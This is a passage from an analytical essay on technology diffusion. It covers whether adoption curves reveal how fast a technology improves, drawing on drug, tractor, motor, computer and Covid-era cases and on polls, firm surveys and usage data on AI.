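The same weakness affects the reanalysis. Its advertising measure has one value per month for all doctors, so the effect it attributes to advertising could come from anything else that increased during 1954, such as published evidence that the drug worked. Van den Bulte and Lilien accept that they could have missed subtle contagion, and later analysts have disputed the marketing effect using the same data. Still, *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) had already concluded from the same doctors, without any advertising data,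 that contagion was not the dominant factor. *Medical Innovation* doesn't seem able to establish how much contagion mattered, and it probably can't establish how much marketing did either.

By the end of the 17 months, 105 of the 121 doctors, or 87 percent, had adopted tetracycline. The drug was the same compound throughout, so the rapid and nearly complete S-curve required no improvement after launch, whatever mixture of salesmen, journals and colleagues persuaded the doctors.

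### Waiting for something better

An expected fall in price can delay adoption, as David and Olsen's rule for buying machines implies, and so can expected improvements in quality. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that expectations about the timing and importance of future improvements strongly influence buyers in many markets, and Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for this. Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, concluded that a firm expecting a series of improvements should buy when the gap between the best technology on sale and its own exceeds a threshold. They also claimed that the threshold is higher when technology is changing faster. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in their proof of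 that claim, so we can't assume it holds in general.

It does hold in a simple case, which also shows why the overall effect could go either way. Suppose a firm can buy a machine for $100,000, will keep it forever and requires a return of 20 percent a year. The machine on sale today would earn $16,000 a year, and the profit from newer models grows at a rate *g*. If the firm waits a year, it loses that year's profit, *A*. In exchange it saves $20,000 in financing costs and gets a machine that earns *gA* more in every later year, which is worth *gA*/0.2 today. It should therefore buy once

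*A* ≥ $20,000 + *gA*/0.2, or *A* ≥ $20,000/(1 − *g*/0.2)

If machines improve by 2 percent a year, the firm buys when the profit reaches about $22,000, which takes 16 years. At 8 percent, it waits for a profit of $33,000, which takes nine years. At 16 percent, it waits for $100,000, which takes more than 11 years. So faster improvement can either bring the purchase forward or delay it.

News about future progress can have an even stronger effect. Suppose buyers have expected a rate of 8 percent and then learn that it will be 16 percent from now on. A firm that was about to buy at $33,000 now waits for $100,000, and sales stop for almost seven years even though the machines are improving twice as fast. The true effect would be smaller because real firms can resell or replace a machine. But an observer who saw only the sales figures would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

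Someone considering a monthly chatbot subscription gains little by waiting for a better model, because they can cancel and usually get the next model for the same fee. A firm has a much stronger reason to wait if it is about to spend heavily on connecting one particular model to its files and procedures, and the next model could make that work unnecessary. Fast progress in AI could therefore encourage individuals to try it while discouraging firms from committing to it.

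### Data that can separate the causes

The most direct remedy is to measure performance, as METR does. A researcher who has measured *g* doesn't need the adoption curve to estimate it, but can still use the curve to learn about the users, such as how much their thresholds differ.

Prices show whether adoption rose because the technology improved quickly or because it got cheaper, but only if they are prices for the same quality of product. If a company charges the same fee every year for a better and better model, its price list doesn't change, even though the cost of any given capability has fallen.

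Comparing groups of users can help distinguish fast improvement from a population of similar users. Suppose there are two otherwise similar groups of law firms, and the first gets twice as much value from a tool as the second. In the threshold model, the second group follows the same curve as the first with a delay of ln 2/(*g* + *f*), the time that value per dollar takes to double. The delay would be 7 months in the fast-improvement and falling-price histories and 14 months in the similar-users one. If an unchanged product spread purely by word of mouth, the delay would depend on who talks to whom. Combined with prices, this comparison could in principle distinguish all four histories. In practice, otherwise similar groups are hard to find. The firms with the most to gain from a legal tool may also be the largest, which hear about new software first and get the most sales calls.

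Data on individuals can deal with part of that difficulty. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, studied a newer prescription drug with information that *Medical Innovation* lacked, including the sales calls each physician received. They also knew who discussed cases with whom, who referred patients to whom, and how much of the drug each physician prescribed. Contagion remained after they controlled for marketing and for any change that affected all the physicians at once, and it was stronger from heavy prescribers of the drug than from light ones. This doesn't contradict the tetracycline reanalysis, because the drugs were so different. The newer one treated a chronic and potentially fatal infection, its results took a long time to appear, and experts were unsure which treatment was best, so a physician had good reason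 to ask a colleague.

Successive versions of a product provide another kind of comparison. In 1987, John Norton and Frank Bass extended the Bass model to cover a new generation that takes users from an old one. Let *m*₁ be the number of potential users of the old generation, *m*₂ the number of further people whom only the new one could attract, and τ the date when the new one goes on sale. Then

users of the old generation = *m*₁*F*₁(*t*)[1 − *F*₂(*t* − τ)]

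users of the new generation = *F*₂(*t* − τ)[*m*₂ + *m*₁*F*₁(*t*)]

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are Bass curves. The second line combines people who would otherwise be using the old generation with people it would never have attracted. If the price is the same and the old version is still available, a fast move to the new one is good evidence that people find it better. A large *m*₂ suggests that it does something useful for people whom the old version couldn't help.

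*A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* points out that Norton and Bass's original model does not separate existing users who upgrade from people who skip the old generation and start with the new one, a limitation Norton and Bass acknowledged. The difference matters because upgraders have used both generations and can compare them, whereas newcomers may be responding to launch publicity. The generalized model counts the two groups separately. Neither model can help if the supplier moves everyone to the new product automatically, because users then don't choose to switch.

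Sudden changes in access can isolate the effect of access on adoption. If a company makes a product free on a certain day, or opens it to a new country, without changing the underlying model, improved capability can't explain a jump in use that week. A comparison with places where nothing changed helps rule out seasonal effects and news. Releasing a better model with the same price and interface would show how much users respond to an improvement. Companies rarely change only one of these things, because they tend to announce a new model, price and design together.

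### A curve fitted to language models

A recent attempt to compare the spread of AI with that of earlier technologies shows how much a fitted curve can leave open. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, fitted a Gompertz curve, which is an S-curve that rises faster early on than a logistic one, to data on language models from 2020 to 2024:

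*L*(*t*) = *A*e^(−*B*e^(−*Ct*))

Here *A* is the ceiling, *B* shifts the curve in time and *C* is the growth rate. The fitted curve had a *B* of 0.927 and a *C* of 1.31, and it accounted for about 87 percent of the variation. Language models had a higher *C* and a lower *B* than mobile phones, personal computers, fixed broadband and electric vehicles. The team calls this "hyper-growth", a rapid rise with no slow initial phase.

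However, the data count the speakers of every language that at least one openly available conversational model covers, not the people who use these models. When a company adds Hindi to a chatbot, the total rises by the number of Hindi speakers, even if none of them ever opens it. The series therefore measures deployment, while some of the comparison series, such as the number of personal computers per 100 people, are much closer to adoption. The paper justifies using speaker coverage as a stand-in on the grounds that people don't buy most chatbots in countable units. This measure is reasonable for the paper's main subject, the neglect of smaller languages, but it makes the comparison of speeds doubtful.

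Occhini and colleagues also measured growth rates in rescaled time instead of years. To fit all the technologies in the same way, they set one unit of time for each technology to the standard deviation of the dates in its series. A unit is about 1.4 years for five yearly observations and about 7.2 years for 25, so the same *C* would mean growth five times slower in the longer series. *B* also depends on the window. The fitted curve is steepest near the middle of the period. Starting the series several years earlier, when conversational models covered almost nobody, would have produced a larger *B* and a visible slow start.

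Even a perfect count of users in ordinary years would not show why use grew. The fit does not account for price, quality or marketing. Occhini and colleagues attribute the early surge mainly to how companies build these products, training one model in hundreds of languages at once and deciding centrally which languages to include. On this explanation, a mediocre model that covered a hundred languages would have produced the same jump as an excellent one.

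*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), a stress test of what rapid automation could do to the economy, uses separate parameters for capability growth, the fall in cost and the speed of diffusion. In its model, the share of all tasks that firms automate is the share that AI can do multiplied by the fraction of those tasks that firms hand over to it. The same level of adoption can therefore reflect different levels of capability. If firms have automated 10 percent of all tasks, AI might be able to do half of all tasks while firms use it for a fifth of those, or it might be able to do a fifth while firms use it for half of those. The model can't be used to explain why adoption is fast or slow, because Chen assumes the speed of diffusion and doesn't derive it from the other two parameters.

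## Did earlier technologies spread fastest when they were improving fastest?

For many older technologies, we have records of performance as well as adoption. We need both to check whether the technologies that improved quickly also spread quickly, because an adoption curve can't show how fast a technology was improving.

Judging whether a technology spread or improved quickly requires typical rates for comparison. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) cites two surveys of how long innovations took to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual adoption. This took 15 years for a group of 21 innovations, and mostly between 15 and 30 years in a larger survey of 265. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) matched 18 products with measurements of the technology inside them. Its figures imply rates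 of improvement with doubling times from about a year and a half for MRI scanners to 25 years for tractor engines.

### The lockdowns of 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic provides the clearest cases of fast adoption with little technical change. The video-calling company Zoom reported a maximum of about 10 million meeting participants a day in December 2019 and more than 200 million in March 2020. Someone who joined three meetings in a day was counted three times, but double counting can't explain a twentyfold rise in three months. Zoom's software changed little between December and March, but offices and schools had closed, so many people could no longer meet in person.

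Remote medical visits rose even more. The US health department counted about 840,000 such visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020 among patients on Medicare, the government's insurance for older people. Patients were avoiding clinics, and Medicare had changed its rules. Before March 2020 it generally paid for a remote visit only if the patient lived in a rural area and went to a medical facility to make the call, but then it started paying for calls from home. Doctors and patients used ordinary phones and video software, so better technology can explain very little of that 63-fold rise.

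Earlier improvements in video calling mattered to its surge in spring 2020. If the lockdowns had come in 2000, few households would have had the connections or cameras for it. By 2020 the technology was good enough, and many people adopted it once their circumstances changed. The surge is therefore evidence of how good video calling had become, but almost no evidence of how fast it was improving that spring.

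QR codes are a similar case, though less well measured. Denso Wave invented them in 1994 to track car parts, and many restaurants put them on tables in 2020 so that customers wouldn't have to handle menus. The most useful recent improvement for those customers was probably that phone cameras could read the codes without a separate app, which iPhones had done since 2017.

A change in the price of an alternative can also cause a surge in adoption. Nuclear power's share of US electricity grew from less than 4 percent in 1971 to 11 percent by 1980 and around 20 percent by 1990, which Manuelli and Seshadri attribute mainly to the rise in oil prices in the 1970s. The dates don't fit this explanation very well, because nuclear plants take years to build, so utilities must have ordered most of the plants running in 1980 before oil prices jumped in late 1973. Higher oil prices may have encouraged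 utilities to finish the plants, but the 1980 share largely reflects decisions made around 1970.

### Motors and computers

Electric motors, by contrast, spread slowly through factories even as they improved. The light bulb dates from 1879, but around 1900 motors still provided less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical drive, a figure that *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* takes from Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Woo and Magee's data on power per kilogram imply a doubling about every 13 years between 1881 and 1929. At that rate, a motor of a given weight would have become nearly three times as powerful by 1900.

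Electricity spread through American factories later. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, cites historians' estimates that it supplied 9 percent of factory horsepower in 1909 and 53 percent in 1929. By another measure, electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to account for 78 percent of capacity.

David's explanation was the layout of the factories, which History News Network describes. In a steam-powered factory, a single huge engine drove belts that ran all the machines at the same speed, and the machines were stacked around it on several floors. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor kept the same building and belts, and gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, which usually meant constructing a new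 building. An owner who wasn't ready to do that would have benefited little from a motor with twice the power per kilogram.

Computers are a more extreme case because they improved much faster. The number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled about every 1.9 years between 1972 and 2006, according to Woo and Magee. Goldschlag reports that 24.6 percent of employed American adults used a computer at work in 1984 and 49.8 percent did in 1997. During those 13 years the transistor count would have risen more than a hundredfold. The share of workers using a computer couldn't rise that much, but half of them still didn't use one at work in 1997.

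Productivity gains took longer still. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports an analysis by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs, who used data on a range of industries to estimate how computing affected productivity after the personal computer went on sale in 1981. The effect was slightly negative for the first four years and statistically significant only after eight. It peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. The national productivity boom associated with the personal computer took about 15 years to appear.

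Peng gives three reasons for the delay. Components such as semiconductors and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, and many uses, especially the internet, became valuable only once enough people were connected. The biggest obstacle was reorganization. Peng estimates that each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and new ways of working, and firms didn't increase their spending on reorganization until the mid-1990s. (Brynjolfsson's estimate is much higher, with a total cost ten times that of the hardware, but it was for networked business systems, while Peng's is a minimum for all kinds of hardware.) The industries that gained most were those that invested most in redesigning their work, rather than the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

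The component prices complicate the claim that computing was purely a case of fast improvement. Transistor counts measure what engineers could put on a chip, but a business in 1985 had to pay for a whole system. Still, someone who judged progress in computing by the productivity statistics of 1990 would have missed one of the fastest sustained improvements on record.

### Tractors

Tractors also spread slowly, and economic historians often concluded that farmers had waited too long to buy them. Threshold calculations like the one David did for the reaper implied that many more farms should have had a tractor by the 1920s. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that in the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, there was another who should have bought one. Prices seemed to support this view, since an average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s,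 when farmers were buying far more of them.

Manuelli and Seshadri argue that this comparison leaves out quality and wages. They measured quality by relating the prices of almost all tractor models produced between 1919 and 1955 to the models' characteristics. The resulting index more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so a farmer in 1955 got a much better machine for roughly the same money. Wages mattered because horses, the alternative to a tractor, took more labor to do the same work. Farm wages were flat from 1910 until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses were a reasonable choice for many farmers until the 1940s.

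They tested this explanation with a model that has no barriers to adoption. Every year, farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land, and they can rent any of these without delay. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model closely tracks the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960, including the S-shape. It is less accurate for horses and mules, whose numbers fall too fast in the model after 1940. Their actual numbers fell from more than 26 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

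Manuelli and Seshadri then reran the model with one cause removed at a time. With wages fixed at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With quality fixed at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. These results don't obviously support their claim that wages were the more important cause.

The model's close fit is also a little less impressive than it seems. The study sets the model's parameters to match the stock of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model. It also averages prices over five years, and acknowledges that this partly stands in for the adjustment costs that the model leaves out. The study therefore makes a good case that adoption can be slow without irrational farmers or broken credit markets, but it can't show that farmers had no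 trouble getting credit.

In Manuelli and Seshadri's data, the quality-adjusted price of tractors fell steeply until the mid-1920s and changed very little afterwards, but adoption sped up after 1940. Even though tractors spread largely because they got better, adoption was fastest well after the quality-adjusted price had fallen fastest. Rising wages help explain the gap. Diesel locomotives may be similar. The first American one dates from 1924, but railroads only switched in the 1940s and 1950s. By then, diesels had become more efficient, and wartime wage increases had made steam engines more expensive to run because they needed larger crews.

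An average quality index can also miss the improvement that matters to a particular buyer. Gross found in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that tractors spread rapidly at first among farms that could use them for the few jobs they did well, but couldn't spread much further until manufacturers developed tractors that could do more kinds of work. A grain farmer and a corn farmer who saw the same horsepower figures could reasonably make different decisions, because only the grain farmer could use the tractor for most of the year's work.

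### Eighteen products

These histories show that people can adopt a technology quickly while it barely changes, or slowly while it improves enormously, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. Economists study factory motors and office computers because the delay is puzzling, and people remember Zoom because its growth was extraordinary. A product that improved and sold steadily would be less likely to be studied or remembered.

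Woo and Magee's 18 products are a better sample for this purpose, although all of them were successes that reached more than half of their potential users. The products include cars, refrigerators, mobile phones and DVD players, and were launched between 1898 and 1997. For each one, Woo and Magee calculated how many percentage points of American households (or farms, or hospitals) adopted it per year at three stages. They compared these speeds with how fast the product's core technology improved, measured, for example, by the power of an electric motor per kilogram or the amount of data that fits on a given volume of optical disc.

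Products with faster-improving technology spread faster. The correlation between improvement rate and adoption speed was 0.53 from launch to 10 percent adoption, 0.38 from 10 to 30 percent, and 0.34 from 30 to 50 percent. In regressions, an improvement rate 10 percentage points a year higher was associated with about 36 percent faster adoption in the first stage, or 24 percent after controlling for price and type of market. By the last stage, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

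Among individual products, the speed of improvement was only loosely related to the speed of adoption. Clothes dryers and laptops each took about 19 years to reach a tenth of households, although motor performance took 24 years to double and microprocessor performance took less than two. Refrigerators, cars, laptops and MRI scanners each took about six years to go from 10 to 30 percent adoption.

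A bigger problem is that Woo and Magee didn't control for launch date. The seven products from before 1940 mostly contain motors and engines, and the eleven from 1965 onward mostly contain electronics. Newer products therefore had faster-improving technology, and they also spread faster, possibly for unrelated reasons. In the paper's published figures, the correlation between launch year and improvement rate is 0.84. Adding launch year to the simplest regression for the first stage cuts the estimated effect of improvement by about three-quarters, and the remaining effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

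The eleven newer products alone lead to much the same conclusion. The correlation between improvement and adoption is about 0.03 from launch to 10 percent. From 10 to 30 percent it is −0.64, so products with faster-improving technology tended to spread more slowly, probably because the group includes computers and hospital scanners, which improved very fast but cost much more than a CD player. Eleven products are too few to show that improvement has no effect, and launch year may absorb some of a real effect. But most of the correlation that Woo and Magee found comes from the difference between old and new products.

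The measurements of improvement are also rough. Five of the products share a single figure for electric motors, and three share a figure for microprocessors. The motor figure measures power per kilogram, which few people consider when choosing a dishwasher. Better measures of what buyers cared about might reveal a stronger relationship.

Woo and Magee also asked whether improvement slows down when adoption does. They found no consistent difference between the improvement rate up to 10 percent adoption and the rate up to 50 percent, so they concluded that adoption flattens because the market fills up. That is plausible for microprocessors, which kept improving long after most households had a computer, but the test is weak. The longer period includes the shorter one, and it ends at 50 percent, when adoption of a typical product is still near its fastest. Their data on car engines suggest that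 improvement did slow. Power per dollar doubled about every five and a half years up to 1925, when half of households had a car, but only about every ten years over the whole period to 1971. Adoption can flatten whether or not improvement slows, so a flattening curve is poor evidence that a technology has stopped improving.

### Why newer products spread faster

Christophe Van den Bulte, one of the researchers who reanalysed the tetracycline data, had earlier measured how quickly 31 electrical household products spread in the United States between 1923 and 1996 (*New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, 2000). A product that reached 5 percent of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. One that reached 5 percent in 1980 took half as long, an estimated 6.9 years.

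Household technology spread twice as fast in 1980 as in 1946, but this doesn't show that it was improving twice as fast. Van den Bulte found that other changes could account for almost all of the difference. Households had more purchasing power, unemployment varied with the business cycle, and the population had changed. The products were different too. Expensive items spread more slowly, while those that needed extensive infrastructure, such as television and cellular phones, spread faster once they had reached 5 percent adoption. So did personal computers and videotape recorders, which had competing standards early on. After Van den Bulte controlled for all this, adoption speed showed no upward trend.

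This doesn't rule out a role for improvement, which the analysis didn't measure. Personal computers and videotape recorders were among the fastest-improving products of the period, so improvement could explain some of what Van den Bulte attributes to the type of product. It is harder to attribute the effect of growing purchasing power to better products, because a family with twice the income can afford a clothes dryer sooner even if the dryer is no better.

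The pattern is similar over longer periods and across countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags in 166 countries over two centuries for 15 technologies, including ones from transport, communications, computing, health care, steel and electricity. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. A 2008 version of the paper, which put the average at 47 years, gives a standard deviation of 39 years, so the average is a poor guide to any one case. It also reports that lags shortened throughout the two centuries, which means the trend began long before the digital technology that people often credit for it.

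Their model shows why shorter lags don't necessarily mean faster improvement. It treats each technology as a series of better and better production methods, and makes a method cheaper to adopt the further it has fallen behind the best one in the world. A country adopts a method once its value covers that cost. In the long run, the lag settles at

*D* = *c* ln(1 + *b*)/*γ*

where *b* measures the barriers to adoption in that country, *γ* is the rate at which the best methods improve, and *c* combines other features of the economy. (*D* is a lag here, not a doubling time.) If *γ* doubles, methods fall behind twice as fast and the lag halves, for example from 40 years to 20. But the lag also halves if a country lowers its barriers enough to halve ln(1 + *b*). Someone who knows only that the lag has shortened can't tell which of these happened.

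Comin and Hobijn inferred most of these lags from how the use of each technology curved over time, because they couldn't observe them directly. They got precise and plausible estimates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It found a similar average lag of 41 years, and the lags again declined over time.

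A country can get a technology after a short lag and still hardly use it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, estimated lag and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies while falling further behind in how intensively they used them. The World Intellectual Property Organization's paper puts average intensity in developing economies at 53 percent of the level in advanced ones.

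Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once the data include intensity, meaning how much people use them. The number of telephone calls, for example, can keep growing after every household has a telephone. Ordinary adoption curves therefore level off partly because they track the share of people or households with a technology, which can't exceed 100 percent.

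### Steps and waits

All these comparisons rely on the assumption that a technology has a rate of improvement, or at least a smooth performance curve. In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets, including computer memory and printers, and found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. This contradicted the common belief that performance follows a single S-curve.

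A follow-up paper, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), covered 25 technologies in six markets. It introduced the Step And Wait model, which estimates how long a technology will go without improving and how large the next improvement will be. The model predicted performance better than eight alternatives, including steady exponential growth and the logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves. Moore's law, defined as a constant doubling time, didn't hold for all the technologies even within a single market.

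Woo and Magee, by contrast, fitted a steady exponential to each of their technologies, and most of the fits were close. The two findings can both be true, because improvement that comes in many steps resembles a straight line when fifty years of it are plotted on a logarithmic scale. The resemblance is stronger with few data points, and Woo and Magee had only six for MRI scanners. An average rate that is accurate over decades can still be badly wrong for the next three years.

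Sood and colleagues also found that recent technologies improve faster than old ones. This pattern makes Woo and Magee's correlation hard to interpret, because improvement and adoption have both sped up over the past century, whether or not one caused the other.

When performance improves in steps with waits between them, it is also harder to compare the speeds of improvement and adoption over a short period. Suppose a technology's performance quadruples all at once every six years, while its adoption rises smoothly from 10 to 90 percent over twelve. In most of those years, only adoption grows. An observer in year four would see a product spreading rapidly with no technical progress since the last step, and could easily conclude that the technology had reached its limit two years before its performance quadrupled again.

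## What do counts of AI users, tokens and revenue measure?

Griliches could measure the adoption of hybrid corn in acres, because each field either grew it or didn't. AI adoption has no comparable unit. Pollsters count people who say they use AI, statistical agencies count firms, and AI companies report users, revenue and *tokens*, the fragments of words that language models read and write. These measures often give different estimates of how widespread AI is and how fast it is spreading, and all of them can rise without any improvement in the best models.

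### People

Three polls of American adults in early 2026 produced almost the same figure for AI use, although their questions differed. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 49 percent "ever use" AI chatbots. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) put use in the past week at 52 percent in the same month, and a March poll by Ipsos (2026) and Epoch AI put it at 50 percent. The first figure should be clearly higher than the other two, because anyone who used a chatbot last week also uses one at least sometimes.

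The polls probably differ in what people count as AI. Pew asked about "chatbots", whereas Ipsos listed services including Gemini and Meta AI, which Google and Meta also build into their other products. Someone who reads AI summaries above their search results, as 60 percent of adults told Pew they do, might tick Gemini on a list without thinking of themselves as a chatbot user. People usually have to open ChatGPT deliberately, and there, as expected, more people say they ever use it (44 percent in the Pew poll) than say they used it in the past week (36 percent in the Edison poll and 31 percent in the Ipsos one).

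Even a single pollster can get very different estimates of how many people use AI each week. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that in Blue Rose Research's polling of American voters, about 60 percent of men and 54 percent of women had used at least one AI tool in the past week. But when the firm asked in November how often people use AI tools, only 39 percent answered "once or twice a week" or more.

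The gap between polls is even wider for heavy use. In February 2026, 24 percent of adults told Pew that they use chatbots daily. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that 8 percent used AI at least six days a week in March, rising to 19 percent by August. That 11-point rise in five months is large, but it is smaller than the 16-point difference between the February and March polls. A chart that joined Pew's February figure to Edelman's August figure would show near-daily use falling.

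Questions about households produce even higher numbers. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that in June 2025 over half of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. That summer, Blue Rose Research found that 36.5 percent of voters used AI tools at least weekly. These results are compatible. If 36.5 percent of individuals use AI weekly and people live in randomly formed pairs, about 60 percent of households contain a weekly user, and counting anyone who used AI in the past two months would raise that share.

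Wording affects measured growth as well as levels. Pew's figure rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, but in 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which includes those who tried one and stopped. The true increase may therefore be larger. Edison found that weekly use rose from 52 to 65 percent between February and May 2026. With samples of 991 and 1,030 people (PPC Land, 2026), the margin of error on the change is about five points, so sampling error alone can't explain the increase. But Edison also added Meta AI to its list of platforms in March, so people who used only Meta AI may have been counted in May but not in February. Gemini gained 13 points and ChatGPT seven. The poll can't show whether people started using Gemini because it had improved or because Google had made it more prominent.

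Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the first wave of a new monthly survey that should make growth in AI use easier to follow. Ipsos questioned 2,015 adults in October. The scale for days of use now stops at "5 or more days", so the survey can't extend the earlier series, in which the share of people who used AI on six or seven days rose from 8 to 19 percent.

Companies' own counts don't rely on people's memories, but each company decides who counts as a user. ChatGPT went from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August. Meta reported a billion monthly users for Meta AI, which it has built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Epoch AI could not tell how many of those users had triggered it by accident. A company can also gain users by reaching new countries. By late 2025, India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States.

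Most of these people were not using a frontier model. According to figures in Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (July 2025), ChatGPT had 6 million paying users out of 110 million in January 2024 and 20 million out of 500 million in April 2025, so the paying share fell from 5.5 to 4 percent. The other 96 percent mainly used free models that were usually well behind the best, or had strictly limited access to the best ones. The user count therefore depends mostly on the quality of the free product, which can improve at a different time from the frontier models.

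### Firms

Surveys differ widely on the share of firms that use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88 percent of respondents to a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organization used AI in at least one function.

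Firm size explains part of the difference. Most firms are small, and the Census figure gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with five employees each and one with 500. If only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 1 percent of firms, but that firm employs about half of all workers. Weighting the Census results by employment raises the figure from 18 percent to 32 percent. The 32 percent includes everyone who works at a firm that uses AI somewhere, whether or not they use it themselves.

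Firm size can't explain the whole difference. Even among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, Bonney and colleagues found adoption of only 50 to 60 percent. McKinsey's survey was global, and the people who chose to answer it may well work at firms unusually interested in AI. The Census figure is the better estimate for American business as a whole.

The McKinsey series also has little room left to grow. It rose from 78 percent in 2024 to 88 percent in 2025, so it can gain at most 12 more points, however much more AI these organizations use. Most further growth in AI use would have to happen inside firms that already count as adopters. In the Census data, 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. In McKinsey's data, fewer than 10 percent of organizations had scaled up AI agents in nearly every function.

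Other counts of firms have different gaps. In mid-2025 the payments company Ramp found that nearly 40 percent of businesses paid for AI products, after adjusting for their mix of industries. But Ramp has data only on its own customers, who may adopt new technology early, as Epoch AI acknowledged. A count of paying firms also misses employees who use AI on their own initiative. In the late-2025 Blue Rose polling, 36 percent of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, while 18 percent said their job provided a chatbot.

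### Hours

Counts of users and firms are a poor measure of how much they use AI. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed working-age American adults to estimate this. Almost 40 percent used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. The range is wide partly because the estimate relies on people's memory of how long they used it.

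AI use at work has become more common since then. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026. Half used AI at work, up from 21 percent in mid-2023, but only 28 percent used it at least a few times a week, including 13 percent who used it daily. If the daily users spent an hour a day with AI and the other 15 percent spent two and a half hours a week, that would be about 2.6 percent of all work hours, assuming a 40-hour week. Doubling the hours for both groups would bring it to about 5 percent, a tenth of the share of employees who used AI at work.

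Average time per user doesn't grow at the same rate as the number of users either. ChatGPT users spent an average of 17 minutes a day in its app in November 2025, only 6 percent more than in March, although the number of weekly users had risen much faster. Gemini users spent 11 minutes, more than twice as long as in March. Using OpenAI's own records, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that larger American public companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, but used it less per employee.

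### Is AI the fastest-adopted technology?

Reports on AI often begin with a claim of record speed. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, write that AI differs from earlier technologies in its "unprecedented adoption speed", and that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rates that AI reached in two. Stanford HAI puts generative AI at 53 percent of American adults under 65 within three years of its first mass-market product, well ahead of the personal computer and the internet at the same age. (The same report puts American adoption at 28.3 percent in the second half of 2025 when it uses Microsoft's measure to compare countries.)

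The comparison depends on the starting dates, which are 1981 for the personal computer, when IBM's went on sale, 1995 for the internet and 2022 for generative AI. For AI, 2022 is a fairer start than 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model. Few people outside the software industry ever used GPT-3 directly, and the other two dates also mark when the general public could first easily buy the product. If the count started in 2020, AI would have taken four years to reach the level that the internet reached in five, and most of its lead would disappear.

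Epoch AI made a more systematic comparison using data on American households and technologies from electricity to the microwave. The time a technology took to reach 70 percent of households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10 percent and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Epoch estimates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10 percent of Americans, and about six months more to reach 30 percent. The 30 percent estimate looks a little high. Epoch estimated American users from the country's share of website visits, and its figures of 500 million users and a 15.7 percent share would give 23 percent in April 2025. Even at 23 percent, ChatGPT was years ahead of the trend.

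Epoch acknowledges that this trend is based mostly on well-known consumer electronics, and only on those that reached 70 percent of households in the data, a cutoff that excludes the internet. It also acknowledges comparing household adoption of those technologies with individual adoption of AI. This understates AI's speed, because a household counts as an adopter as soon as one member is.

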